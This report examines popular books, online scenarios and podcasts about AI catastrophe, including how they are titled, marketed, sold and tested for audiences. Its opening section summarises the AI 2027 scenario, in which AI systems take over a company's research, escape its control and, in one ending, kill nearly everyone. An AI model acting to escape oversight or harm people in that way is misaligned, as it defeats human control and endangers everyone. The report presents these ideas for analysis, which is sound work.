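# Popular Books and Media on AI Catastrophe: How They Are Made, Sold and Received

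## What is mass-market writing on AI catastrophe, and where did it come from?

Mass-market writing on AI catastrophe consists of books, online scenarios, podcasts, videos and films in which authors tell a general audience that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may destroy humanity or take away its control over the future. The idea dates from the first years of electronic computing, and the popular genre from the late 1980s. Three works from 2025 show how much the genre can vary.

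In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the American non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue that if any company or country builds a machine much smarter than people, everyone will die. They call for an immediate halt to the attempt. *AI 2027*, a story that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues put online in April 2025, follows a fictional company whose AI systems take over its research during 2027 and then escape its control. In the story's "race" ending, AI kills nearly everybody with biological weapons in mid-2030, while in its "slowdown" ending humans stay in charge. On The Diary Of A CEO's podcast episode *These Are The Only 5 Jobs That Will Remain In 2030* (2025), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy said that unemployment could reach 99% within five years, as Burleigh (2025) reported in *AI expert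 says it's 'not a question' that AI will take over*.

The formats differ in price and length. The American hardback of Yudkowsky and Soares, a trade book (one sold to general readers through ordinary bookshops), has 256 pages and a list price of $30, and the British audiobook lasts a little over six hours. AI 2027 is free to read and puts much of its reasoning in expandable notes. The podcast episode lasts 90 minutes and carries advertisements for two sponsors. Long magazine articles and documentaries also belong to the genre. Fiction films took up the theme long before most of these. In a lecture at Gresham College in London, Wilks (2019) gave HAL 9000, the malign ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as the most famous case.

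Material also moves between formats. The podcast episode's notes link to a shop page for Yampolskiy's book. On a web page headed *Why "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" matters*, the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, invites the book's readers to join its mailing list and points them to a textbook it developed.

### The basic terms

Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at essentially every mental task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar, meaning AI that matches skilled humans across most mental work. Definitions of AGI vary, which matters when somebody announces a date for it. Lockwood, who collects such forecasts, quotes an August 2026 report in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected the company to have an internal system by the end of the year that met his own definition of AGI.

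An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of human control over the future. The term covers a world in which people live comfortably under machines they can never overrule, but not a disaster that kills ten million people and leaves the survivors able to rebuild.

People in the field use "p(doom)" for the probability that a person puts on AI causing an existential catastrophe. The figure combines at least two judgements. To use invented numbers, suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that anybody builds superintelligence this century, and a 95% chance of catastrophe if they do. Leaving aside disasters from weaker systems, that person's p(doom) for the century is 0.60 × 0.95, or 57%. Someone who agrees about the danger but sees only a 10% chance that anybody builds superintelligence this century would have a p(doom) of 9.5%. P(doom) figures are therefore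 hard to compare unless each comes with a time span and a statement of what it assumes.

A timeline is a forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive, and a short timeline puts it within a few years. Forecasters summarise their timelines in two ways that readers easily confuse. The median is the date by which they think arrival is as likely as not. The mode is the single year they think most likely. Here is how an imaginary forecaster, writing in 2025, might spread the probability of AGI:

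| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 18% | 28% |
| 2028 | 14% | 42% |
| 2029 | 10% | 52% |
| 2030 or later, or never | 48%, with no single year above 9% | |

The modal year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the running total first passes 50%. This forecaster can honestly call 2027 the most likely year and still think there is a 72% chance that it will end without AGI. The mode often comes before the median in forecasts of this kind because AGI cannot arrive earlier than the present but could arrive decades from now, and those late dates make the median later. AI 2027 is a real example. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to it explaining that 2027 had been their modal year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

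### Possible, likely and near

An author who warns of catastrophe may be claiming that it is possible, likely or near. Reviewers and readers tend not to distinguish these claims, although each needs its own evidence. In this report, "alarm" means the claim that catastrophe is likely, near or both, whether or not that claim is right.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued mainly that an AI catastrophe was possible and should be taken seriously early. Khatchadourian (2015), in the New Yorker profile *The Doomsday Invention*, kept the conditions when summarising the thesis: AI might pose a greater danger than any earlier technology, and humanity risks extinction if it manages the development badly. Bostrom compared humanity to children playing with a bomb and wrote, "We have little idea when the detonation will occur." In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, another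 Oxford philosopher, estimated the chance of such a catastrophe at about one in ten over the next hundred years, which is too low to call likely but still the largest single risk on Ord's list.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a much stronger claim about likelihood, but no definite claim about dates. Their title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, leaves out most of the condition. *Book Review*, an essay on the forum site GreaterWrong, gives the full claim, which is that if anyone builds superintelligence under anything like present conditions, with anything close to current techniques, then everyone dies. The essay's writer would add "probably" but otherwise agrees. The American subtitle is *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, but the heading of Publishers Weekly's trade review, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has "Will" instead of "Would", which makes the prediction unconditional.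 The reviewer did note that Yudkowsky and Soares think people can still prevent the outcome through treaties and limits on how many specialised chips anyone may link together.

*When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, gives no year. It classes the question as a "hard call" and compares its writers to the physicist Leo Szilard, who could warn the American government about atomic weapons in 1939 without knowing that the first would be ready in six years. The page does cite other people's forecasts. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected general AI in 2049 when asked in 2021, in 2037 a year later, and in 2033 a year after that. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, had given AI a 2.3% chance of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025; AI reached that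 standard in July 2025. This evidence shows that nobody can rule out an early arrival, which is a weaker claim than that arrival is near. The weaker claim is enough to support the website's call for governments to act before anyone knows the date.

Kokotajlo and colleagues reverse the emphasis. They call it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade, and their story depends on speed. Only one of its two endings is catastrophic. They admit that much of it is guesswork, and a scenario describes in detail one possible future, which its writers may think more or less probable. The notes to The Diary Of A CEO episode combine several kinds of prediction: AI "could" end humanity, superintelligence "could" trigger a global collapse by 2027, and AI "will" take 99% of jobs. Few authors have argued that catastrophe is likely but distant. Hugo de Garis, an AI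 researcher, did so in *The Artilect War* (2005), where he predicts that a war over whether to build godlike machines will kill billions late this century.

Only the claim that powerful AI is near can be tested just by waiting. If 2027 passes without the predicted events, that counts against anyone who predicted them for that year, but hardly at all against Yudkowsky and Soares. If a short timeline proves correct, that will not yet show whether the new systems will kill anyone.

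### Numbers in titles

Many of these works have a number in the title, which can be a year, a count or a probability. *AI 2027* has a year, and the podcast title has both a count (five jobs) and a year. A probability would usually be somebody's p(doom), or a figure such as Yampolskiy's 99%, but none of the well-known trade books has one in its title.

Years, counts and probabilities each cause a different problem. A year in a title goes out of date, whatever the author meant by it. A count leads the audience to expect a list, but Burleigh's account of the podcast episode doesn't name five jobs. Yampolskiy's words there describe a category of work for which, "for whatever reason", people prefer another human. A probability is nearly impossible to refute from a single event, because a forecast of 20% is consistent with either outcome.

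### From *Mind Children* to *Obsolete*

Alan Turing gave the basic warning in 1951. In a passage that Wilks quotes, he imagined people keeping thinking machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, and thought that even then the species should "feel greatly humbled". In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good added a mechanism, the "intelligence explosion", in which a machine better than people at designing machines would design a still better one, and so on. Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, a review of Bostrom, repeats Good's remark that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Publishers have used the phrase ever since, usually leaving out that condition.

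Roboticists wrote the early popular books, and they were not all worried. Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University, in *Mind Children* (1988), expected machines of human ability from about 2010 and welcomed them as humanity's descendants. Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at Reading, took a darker view in *March of the Machines* (1997), with a picture of 2050 in which machines rule and people serve. Its subtitle was *Why the New Race of Robots Will Rule the World*, so the flat, frightening title is nothing new. De Garis's book followed in 2005. (The religion scholar Robert Geraci later argued that "apocalyptic" books of this sort help to win prestige and money for their authors' field.)

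In April 2000 Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, published an essay in Wired called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Joy had read Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil and took their forecasts seriously, but drew the opposite conclusion. Joy argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could all produce things that copy themselves, and that the safe course was to give up some lines of research. The essay is a precedent, from inside the industry, for the modern demand for a halt.

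James Barrat, a documentary film-maker, brought the subject to a large trade publisher in *Our Final Invention: Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era* (2013). Barrat argued that competition would produce human-level AI, and soon afterwards something far beyond it, before anyone knew how to control either. Oxford University Press published Bostrom's book a year later. Khatchadourian called it "a dense meditation" and a curious New York Times best-seller. Elon Musk and Bill Gates recommended it. Many AI researchers thought the fear implausible or a distraction. One compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and Khatchadourian observed that robots at the time could barely open doors. Wilks later argued that science fiction had helped to motivate Bostrom's revival of the idea. Khatchadourian reported that Bostrom dislikes science fiction, which is some evidence against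 this, although a writer can absorb a theme without enjoying the genre.

The objection that machines are too weak to be dangerous was more convincing in 2015 than it is now. Reason's reviewer reported that about half of AI researchers expected human-level AI by mid-century and about a tenth expected it within ten years. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues opened their scenario by noting that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years.

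Between Bostrom's book and that moment, the writers were mostly established scientists and scholars with a measured tone. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark laid out a range of futures in *Life 3.0* (2017), some of them very good. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that engineers should stop building machines that pursue fixed goals and instead build ones that remain uncertain about what people want. Ord discussed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and was then running another AI company, wrote in *The Coming Wave* (2023) that AI and synthetic biology would spread quickly and that states might fail to contain them. He worried mainly about misuse and the weakening of governments, rather than a machine that turns on its makers.

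The change of tone in 2025 was deliberate. Scott Alexander, who had also rewritten *AI 2027* in livelier prose, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that Yudkowsky and Soares had "reached new heights of unambivalence". He attributed this to a disagreement about tactics among people who all fear AI catastrophe. One camp thinks that caution preserves access to universities, companies and governments. MIRI thinks that the public is tired of careful phrasing and might act on a plain statement. Alexander says that both camps sincerely believe what they say, and that each also thinks its own style is more persuasive.

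The authors' backgrounds changed too. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote as the heads of an organisation with a policy demand, and Kokotajlo wrote as a former OpenAI employee. Barrat returned in 2025 with *The Intelligence Explosion*. In 2026 the journalist Garrison Lovely published *Obsolete*, subtitled *The AI Industry's Trillion-Dollar Race to Replace Us — and How to Stop It*. It covers jobs, corporate power and extinction together, whereas earlier authors had tended to treat them separately.

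Publishers show no such clear trend. Moravec and Bostrom published with university presses, Harvard and Oxford, while Russell (Viking), Suleyman (Crown), and Yudkowsky and Soares (Little, Brown) later published with imprints of large commercial houses. But Barrat had a commercial publisher before Bostrom's book appeared, and Lovely's publishers, OR Books and Nation Books, are small. The safer conclusion is that by the 2020s a large commercial house would publish a book about human extinction by AI as ordinary business.

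### The rival shelf

Shoppers who looked up *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at the American bookseller Barnes & Noble also saw books that contradict it or deal with other questions about AI. *The AI Con*, by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, and *AI Snake Oil*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, criticise inflated claims about what AI can do. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* is a reporter's account of OpenAI and the people and places harmed by its growth. Melanie Mitchell's earlier *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019) is sceptical in a gentler way, arguing that people overestimate how much the machines understand.

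Optimists write books about AI too. In 2005, Kurzweil predicted that humans would merge with their machines in a "singularity" in 2045, and he repeated the forecast in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). McKinsey's *10 books, one big question* (2026) recommends Josh Tyrangiel's *AI for Good*, about people who use AI to fix practical problems.

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, divide the wider argument along similar lines. They compare believers in existential risk with "accelerationists", who want AI as fast as possible, and with critical scholars, who care about present harms such as surveillance and biased systems. They argue that all three groups treat the path of the technology as more or less fixed, and that this narrows the choices governments consider. Their evidence is thin, since they use only one manifesto from each group, and the one for existential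 risk comes from MIRI. The criticism also fits the books' titles better than the policies they propose, since Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their book to persuade governments that they can stop.

Sceptical books also have strong titles. "Con" and "snake oil" are accusations of fraud against an industry, and they are as blunt as the prediction that "everyone dies", so a blunt title alone doesn't show that a publisher is selling fear of extinction.

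## How is a bestselling book on AI extinction made and sold?

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is the easiest book of its kind to study for how it was made and sold, because MIRI ran much of the campaign in public and explained its reasons. MIRI had spent most of its existence doing technical research on how to build advanced AI safely, but around 2022 it switched to warning people about the danger. MIRI (2025) told donors that its efforts in 2025 had centred on the book.

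### The manuscript

Yudkowsky and Soares had published for years, mostly online and for readers who already cared about the subject. This was their first mass-market book. They kept it to about 60,000 words, mixed parables with argument, and told one story of how extinction might happen. Perhaps a hundred or more people commented on drafts, but for focus groups the authors wanted people who knew nothing about AI risk. They put their replies to better-informed sceptics on the book's website.

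Some people in the field disliked this choice because they feared that writers who practise on newcomers get better at allegory but worse at explanations that would persuade experts, whose support a treaty might need. In *More Was Possible*, Collier later found the book more accessible than the authors' earlier work but significantly less coherent.

Using a commercial publisher also delayed the book. MIRI announced it in May 2025 for publication on 16 September. One reader asked why anyone who thought the threat was imminent would hold back a warning for four months. MIRI's side replied that self-publishing would have reached a much smaller audience, and that a more typical schedule would have taken another three to twenty months.

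### One title, three subtitles

Early US retail listings for Yudkowsky and Soares's book carried the subtitle *Why AI Is on Track to Kill Us All, and How We Can Avert Extinction*, which still appears in the web address of one shop's page. The final American subtitle, *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, makes a narrower claim. It replaces "on track", which describes where the world is heading now, with the conditional "would", and the word "superhuman" excludes today's chatbots. It also drops the hopeful second half. Bodley Head, which published the book in Britain on 18 September, chose *The Case Against Superintelligent AI*, which does not mention death.

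Readers who asked about the differences were told only that many people have a say in subtitles and covers, and that each country's publisher judges its own market. Between the early listing and the printed book, the subtitle became more exact, while the main title, the most alarming part, did not change. These changes do not fit the idea that a sales department pushed the two authors towards alarm.

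Few people liked the cover at first. It had white capitals on a black background, and several supporters thought it looked like a placeholder or a self-published book. Some drew alternatives, and others bet on a prediction market about whether the publisher, which usually has the final say over artwork, would change it.

### Why a blunt title makes an endorsement worth more

The authors and their allies collected endorsements from well outside the usual circle, including from Ben Bernanke, the Nobel-winning economist and former chair of the US Federal Reserve; the geneticist George Church; the computer security expert Bruce Schneier; Jack Shanahan, a retired general who set up the Pentagon's AI centre; and several former national security officials. Personal connections helped. One supporter still played board games online every week with a childhood friend whose father was a prominent economist.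 The supporter gave the friend an advance copy, and the friend liked it enough to recommend it to Bernanke.

Supporters argued that the title made these endorsements more valuable. A stranger who sees *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on a table first wonders whether the authors are cranks, and an endorsement from a general or a central banker does much to ease that doubt. The same endorsements would add little to a book with a mild title, because important people often recommend such books.

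To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a respected person would endorse a mildly titled AI book 30% of the time if its argument were sound and 20% of the time if it were not. An endorsement is then only 1.5 times as likely for a sound argument as for an unsound one. If a frightening title lowers those figures to 6% and 1%, endorsements become much rarer, but each is stronger evidence of soundness because it is six times as likely for a sound argument.

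Critics replied that a publisher prints the endorsements it receives but not the refusals. On the same numbers, an author who sent an unsound book to 300 respected people would still expect three endorsements, compared with 18 for a sound one. A reader who sees three famous names therefore learns little without knowing how many people the author approached. One critic contrasted this with job references, which are useful even though the applicant picks them, because only a few people have worked with the applicant and they know the applicant well. MIRI's side answered that they had not sent out many copies, had mostly chosen people whose views on AI they did not know, and had heard few negative reactions. They admitted that some people who never replied might have disliked the book.

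The endorsements are also weaker than the title. On the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Schneier calls it "sober but highly readable" and the risks of AI "very real", though in 2023 he had written that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. Suzanne Spaulding, a former under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, says on the same site that Yudkowsky and Soares raise a serious issue that demands attention. Both statements support reading the book, but not the title's claim that "everyone dies".

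*Yudkowsky and Soares Announce Major New Book*, Bensinger's appeal to MIRI's supporters, includes a call for humanity to wake up from the British actor and writer Stephen Fry, with an expletive starred out. The British publisher's copy for the paperback of Yudkowsky and Soares's book has only "we must wake up".

### Four months of orders in one week

Bensinger asked supporters above all to preorder. An order placed in May counts as a sale only when the book comes out, so every preorder falls into the first week. Shortly before publication, a supporter reported from one of the authors' question sessions that preorders stood at about 5,000. That many sales in a single week can be enough for a national bestseller list, whereas spread over the 18 weeks since the announcement they would come to fewer than 280 a week, far too few for any such list.

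According to Bensinger, 10,000 preorders would probably put the book on the bestseller list, 20,000 would almost certainly do so, and 50,000 would be "blowing the publishing industry's mind". Orders placed by mid-June, and to a lesser extent by mid-July, would influence how many copies the publisher printed. A larger printing leaves shops with more stock, which they then promote and display.

Bensinger asked for individual purchases because the people who compile bestseller lists discount bulk orders, though a few copies for friends were fine. Bensinger also welcomed "crazy schemes" to spread the book and introductions to famous people. MIRI could make these requests because it had spent twenty years building what Bensinger called a community of friends and allies, which few first-time trade authors have. Yudkowsky and Soares also offered two online events only for people who had preordered.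 At the first, on 10 August, Soares talked with Tim Urban, who writes the popular blog Wait But Why and had endorsed the book.

None of this was secret, and publishers routinely encourage preorders. But it means that a high first-week rank shows that many people wanted the book before they could read it or see a review. In this case, an organisation had spent four months asking its own followers to buy it.

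### Billboards, subways and interviews

MIRI held a competition to design the advertisements. It offered up to four prizes of $1,000, for a San Francisco billboard, a poster in the Washington or New York subway, and anything else that proved useful, such as a T-shirt or a trailer, with smaller prizes of $200 also possible. Entries closed on 10 August. MIRI planned to run about half of its outdoor advertising before publication and half after. It said that a good design was worth far more than the prize and that it was relying on goodwill.

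The entrants' discussion showed how hard it is to advertise a book about extinction. Big red letters on black looked like a film poster, and people who mistook the advertisement for one would not look for a book. One entrant added the line "This is not a metaphor". Others thought half the public would take even that as a figure of speech and the other half would wonder why it was there.

One entrant drafted an advertisement telling passers-by that superintelligence was close. A member of the small group choosing the advertisements asked for "may be close", because the book leaves the date open. This person argued that the public hears every claim in an advertisement as equally confident and will reject the whole message if one part proves false. The entrant disagreed, arguing that an advertisement has to give people a reason to act now, and would rather convince 20 people who felt the urgency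 than 100 who did not. MIRI was willing to lose some sales over the wording, if saying that superintelligence is close does sell more books.

The interviews and press coverage reached very different audiences. The book's website lists the New York Times technology podcast Hard Fork, the nationalist talk show War Room, CNN, the BBC, National Public Radio and AARP, the American organisation for older people. Soares offered to use the publicists' advice to help people with large followings choose when to post about the book. In *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" release day!* (2025), MIRI published discussion questions and offered to support reading groups, possibly with copies of the book.

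### What number 8 means

The book entered the New York Times hardcover nonfiction list at number 8 and the paper's combined list of print and e-books at number 7. The Bestseller Observatory's *Hardcover Nonfiction* (2025), a copy of the hardcover list dated 5 October, shows it one place below Jonathan Haidt's *The Anxious Generation*, which had been on the list for 78 weeks. A week later the book was no longer on the hardcover list, according to The New York Times' *New York Times Hardcover Nonfiction Bestsellers* (2025).

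The Times ranks books on one week's sales, which shops and online sellers report to it in confidence. It publishes the ranks about two weeks later, without the number of copies sold. It lists cookbooks, self-help and similar titles separately. Publishers Weekly's *Hardcover Bestsellers* (2025) has a single nonfiction chart and ranked the book 13th in its first week. Five of the twelve books above it were cookbooks or self-help. Without them it would have been eighth, its rank on the Times list.

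The Publishers Weekly chart uses BookScan, a service that counts most printed books sold in the United States but no e-books or audiobooks. For many weeks the magazine gives copies sold as well as ranks, which shows how many sales a rank represents. The figures below come from Publishers Weekly's *Hardcover Frontlist Nonfiction* (2025) for a week in early September and from Publishers Weekly for the week after the book's launch.

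| Place in the chart | Copies, week to 6 September 2025 | Copies, week to 27 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,871 | 170,124 |
| 5 | 16,174 | 14,448 |
| 10 | 5,422 | 11,524 |
| 15 | 4,153 | 6,006 |
| 25 | 2,530 | 3,694 |

The 170,124 copies were of Kamala Harris's campaign memoir, *107 Days*. Reaching tenth place took more than twice as many copies at the end of the month as at the beginning.

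*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* probably sold between 5,400 and 9,200 printed copies in America in its launch week, which ended on 20 September. These two charts do not cover that week, but they include sales figures for two books ranked near it. It was thirteenth that week, and David McCullough's *History Matters* was ninth. *History Matters* had sold 15,205 copies by 27 September, 5,988 of them in the latest week, so neither book can have sold more than 9,217 in the launch week. The lower limit comes from Joseph Nguyen's *Don't Believe Everything You Think*, a steady seller, which was fifteenth. It sold 16,896 copies between 6 and 27 September, 6,006 of them in the last week, which leaves 10,890 for the two weeks before, or about 5,400 a week.

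In its second week the book was not in the top 25, so it sold fewer than 3,694 copies, a fall of at least about a third. Steep falls are normal. *History Matters* fell by about 35% between the same two weeks, and *The Biblio Diet*, a Christian health book, by about 80%. Preorders make the fall steeper because they shift later sales into the first week.

A place on a bestseller list shows how a book ranked in one week and is a poor measure of readership. A book that sold 5,440 copies in a week would have ranked tenth on the BookScan chart in the first week of September and seventeenth in the last. The Times also does not rank books by a simple count of sales. In the week to 27 September it ranked Steven Pinker's *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows* twelfth, although the book was outside BookScan's top 25 and two books the Times ranked lower were in it. The Times does not publish the formula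 that would explain this.

Neither the publisher nor MIRI has released a sales total. Publishers Weekly's calendar of September releases listed "75,000 copies" beside the title, which appears to be the publisher's announced print run and is not a count of sales. The same calendar listed 600,000 for Elizabeth Gilbert's memoir and 1.5 million for Dan Brown's new novel. James Barrat's *The Intelligence Explosion* came out on the same day as Yudkowsky and Soares's book, at the same $30 price, and did not reach Publishers Weekly's top 15. This suggests that the subject alone could not put a book on the list, though it is only one comparison and the books differed in much besides their marketing.

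Claims that almost no book sells more than a few copies are a poor basis for comparison. In *No, Most Books Don't Sell Only a Dozen Copies*, Willison relays the writer Lincoln Michel's correction that the often-repeated figure of 99 copies came from one year's sales of every book in BookScan's system, not from a new book's lifetime sales.

A week on the bestseller list gives a publisher a label it can use permanently. The American publisher's description of Yudkowsky and Soares's book opens with "Instant New York Times bestseller", and the copy for the British paperback, due in September 2026, repeats the phrase. MIRI called the launch a success, which would be fair if judged by its stated aim of a bestseller. But Bensinger's appeal referred to the book selling "shockingly, absurdly well", and American print sales in the first two weeks were well short of that, at under 13,000 copies.

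### A small press: *Obsolete*

Garrison Lovely (2026), in *"Sam Altman Would Hate It." My Book Obsolete is Available for Preorder*, also asked followers to order his book early, but directly from the publisher. They would get 15% off, receive the book in May, weeks before its general release on 23 June, and support an independent press. Groups could get larger discounts on bulk orders.

Most of this would be bad advice for anyone trying to reach a bestseller list, because shipping some copies in May and the rest in June spreads sales over several weeks, and the compilers of the lists discount bulk orders. But a small press needs money and proof of demand before it needs a place on a list, and Lovely told readers that early orders would show "there's an audience" for the book. MIRI could focus mainly on first-week sales because Little, Brown could already put books in shops across the country.

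Lovely's subtitle also changed. At the preorder stage it described the AI industry as racing to "Replace You", which became "Replace Us" by publication. Lovely gave no reason for the change. "Replace Us" suits a book that ends by asking readers to organise together, while "Replace You" appeals to each reader's worry about a job.

The general release was delayed beyond July. When the book came out, Lovely announced that retailers had already run out of paperbacks and that more were coming sooner than the shops expected. The e-book was Amazon's top new release in technology, and the audiobook was the top new release in computer science. The Guardian and The Nation published extracts, and Daron Acemoğlu, another Nobel-winning economist, endorsed the book. Max Tegmark endorsed both this book and Yudkowsky and Soares's.

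It is hard to estimate readership from any of this. A sell-out means that demand exceeded the stock, and small presses print cautiously. If the shops had held 2,000 copies (an invented figure), 2,000 sales would have cleared the stock, but the same sales would have used up less than 3% of a printing of 75,000. Amazon's category ranks are just as hard to interpret. During the preorder campaign for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one supporter noted that it ranked fifth in Amazon's technology category and 4,537th among all books. Lovely's announcement is good evidence of strong demand in the first few days, but it is little help in comparing the sales with those of Yudkowsky and Soares.

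### Machine-written books

More than 3.5 million of the new books available to Americans in 2025, about 85% of that year's titles, were self-published, according to Krass in *AI-Assisted Writing*. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, have made such books very cheap to produce. Krass mentions Bill Johns, who has 445 books for sale on Amazon, all written by ChatGPT, some of which have never sold a copy. He tries to add ten a week, the most that Amazon allows.

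The broadest evidence comes from a study by the economists Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel, which covers e-books on all subjects and does not single out books about AI. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary of their work, reports that Amazon's monthly releases rose from about 100,000 in 2020–22 to more than 300,000 by late 2025. Reimers and Waldfogel sampled 333,000 titles to represent the roughly 10 million e-books published between 2020 and 2025, and added all 479,000 books published in eight subcategories since 2008. They judged quality mainly by how many reader ratings a book had collected, adjusted for its age. This is a measure of popularity, which they checked against estimated sales.

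Average quality fell, most of all in the categories that grew fastest, but readers do not buy the average book. The 200th-best new book in a category in a given month was better than the 200th-best used to be. Both can happen when the number of new books grows. If ten people throw darts and thirty worse players join them, the average throw gets worse, but the tenth-best throw may well be closer to the centre.

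The economists estimated how this affected readers' consumer surplus, the value buyers get from a purchase beyond the price they pay. Releases rose from 3.6 million in 2020–22 to 6.7 million in 2023–25, and the surplus rose by about 5% even though average quality fell. If the number of books had stayed the same, the fall in quality would have cut the surplus by 13%. If output stayed at three times its old level, the gain would be about 10%.

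Another research team, whose work Krass describes, looked for machine-written books directly by running 14,419 self-published genre novels through an AI-text detector. In a fifth of the novels, AI text made up more than a quarter of the manuscript, and these novels accounted for 12% of copies sold and about 11% of revenue. The researchers concluded that such books take sales and chart places from human authors by sheer volume. They also compared the cumulative number of books in their sample, which grew 38-fold between January 2023 and March 2026, with quarterly sales, which grew 7-fold. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because a running total that starts near zero will always grow quickly. The team studied only fiction, so its percentages may not hold for a book about AI policy.

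There is no well-documented case of a machine-written imitation or fake "summary" of a leading book on AI risk, although nobody seems to have searched for them systematically. Some summaries are legitimate, such as the one of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the Center for AI Safety offers to its mailing list.

The new titles have so far made less difference at the top of the market, where Reimers and Waldfogel found no statistically significant improvement among the top 100 books. A title with a large publisher, famous endorsers and several thousand preorders mostly competes with similar books. A first-time author who self-publishes a warning about AI competes with three times as many new e-books as in 2022.

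## How do podcasts, videos and films package AI risk?

Video makers and podcasters can learn which words draw an audience much faster than book publishers, who have to settle a title before printing. Someone who makes an online video can change its title an hour after release, or show different titles to different viewers and keep whichever does best. The Diary Of A CEO and 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, both test titles this way and have described their methods publicly.

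### How a video finds viewers

YouTube presents each video as a title and a still image, called a thumbnail. Each showing of the pair is an impression, and the click-through rate is the share of impressions that lead to a click. According to YouTube's *A/B test titles & thumbnails*, a help page for creators, the site shows a video more often if it has a strong click-through rate and holds a large share of viewers' time. A video that pleases its first viewers therefore reaches more people, whose clicks and viewing can spread it further, but a good video with a dull title may never reach that wider audience.

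In June 2024 YouTube began giving most channels a built-in tool for split-testing thumbnails, and it later added titles. A creator uploads up to three versions, and YouTube divides the audience into roughly equal groups and shows each group a different one. Within two weeks it names a winner, or reports that the versions did about equally well or that the result was inconclusive.

The winner is the version with the most watch time, which may not be the one with the most clicks. YouTube (2024) explained that watch time already takes account of clicks, because nobody can watch without clicking first. Creators who pay too much attention to clicks risk making clickbait, and viewers who feel cheated leave early. Many testing tools from other companies go by clicks alone, so they can produce a different winner. Some invented figures show how:

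| Title | Clicks per 1,000 impressions | Average minutes watched | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 50 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Frightening, and viewers soon feel misled | 80 | 10 | 800 |
| Frightening, and most viewers stay | 80 | 15 | 1,200 |

In a test based on clicks, either frightening title would beat the mild one. YouTube's test rules out the one that makes people leave, but the other would still win, whether or not it was accurate. A viewer who comes for a false claim, enjoys the conversation and never notices the mismatch still adds to the watch time. The test also compares only the uploaded versions, so the winner is certain to be accurate only if all three are.

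### Testing at The Diary Of A CEO

Steven Bartlett, a British entrepreneur who made his name in social media marketing, started The Diary Of A CEO as a hobby, and the first episode had fewer than 30 downloads. By November 2026 the show had more than 20 million YouTube subscribers and a production team of about 15, and Bartlett expected it to bring in $60 million to $70 million that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Steven Bartlett* (2026). The show covers AI along with health, business, politics and aliens.

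Bartlett has a "failure team", and he told an audience in New York that its leader's job is to raise the failure rate. BusinessCloud, which reported the remark, explained that the aim is to run more experiments, most of which will presumably fail. The experiments cover thumbnails, formats and AI-generated episodes. The Publish Press, a newsletter about online creators, described another of the team's tools, which uses eye-tracking and feedback from test viewers to find the boring parts of an episode so that editors can cut them before release. This could easily work against careful speakers, whose qualifications are rarely the most gripping part of an interview.

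Business Insider's *'The Diary of a CEO' host Steven Bartlett explains* reported Bartlett's figures for two of the changes. An exclamation mark at the end of a title raised the click-through rate by 0.2%, and switching thumbnails from green to red raised it by 1.4%. It is unclear whether these are percentage points or relative increases. For an episode with 10 million impressions and a 5% click-through rate, the exclamation mark would add 20,000 clicks if the figure means percentage points, but only 1,000 if it means a relative increase.

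Percentage points seem more likely, because the smaller effect would be extremely hard to detect. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a click rate of 5.0% from 5.2% takes about 190,000 impressions of each version, but distinguishing 5.00% from 5.01% takes about 75 million. Most small channels get too few impressions for even the easier test, but a show of this size can measure the effect of a punctuation mark. Bartlett's figures also measure clicks, which YouTube's own test does not use to choose a winner. They concern punctuation and colour, so they are not evidence that frightening claims do better.

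A larger effect came from advertising. During recordings, Bartlett presses a small trackpad when the guest says something striking. The team then uses AI to turn these moments into Facebook advertisements, with the best-performing sentences as titles and thumbnails. Bartlett told an audience in Sydney in 2024 that this had raised the advertisements' click-through rate from 1–2% to 20%, according to B&T's *The Diary Of A CEO Host Steven Bartlett Reveals the “1% Move”*. The figure comes from a talk to marketers, and the account doesn't rule out other causes, such as a change in who saw the advertisements. Still, a tenfold rise would be hard to explain by chance. Because the method selects sentences that work without their context, it can leave out the conditions on a forecast, which are usually in the surrounding sentences.

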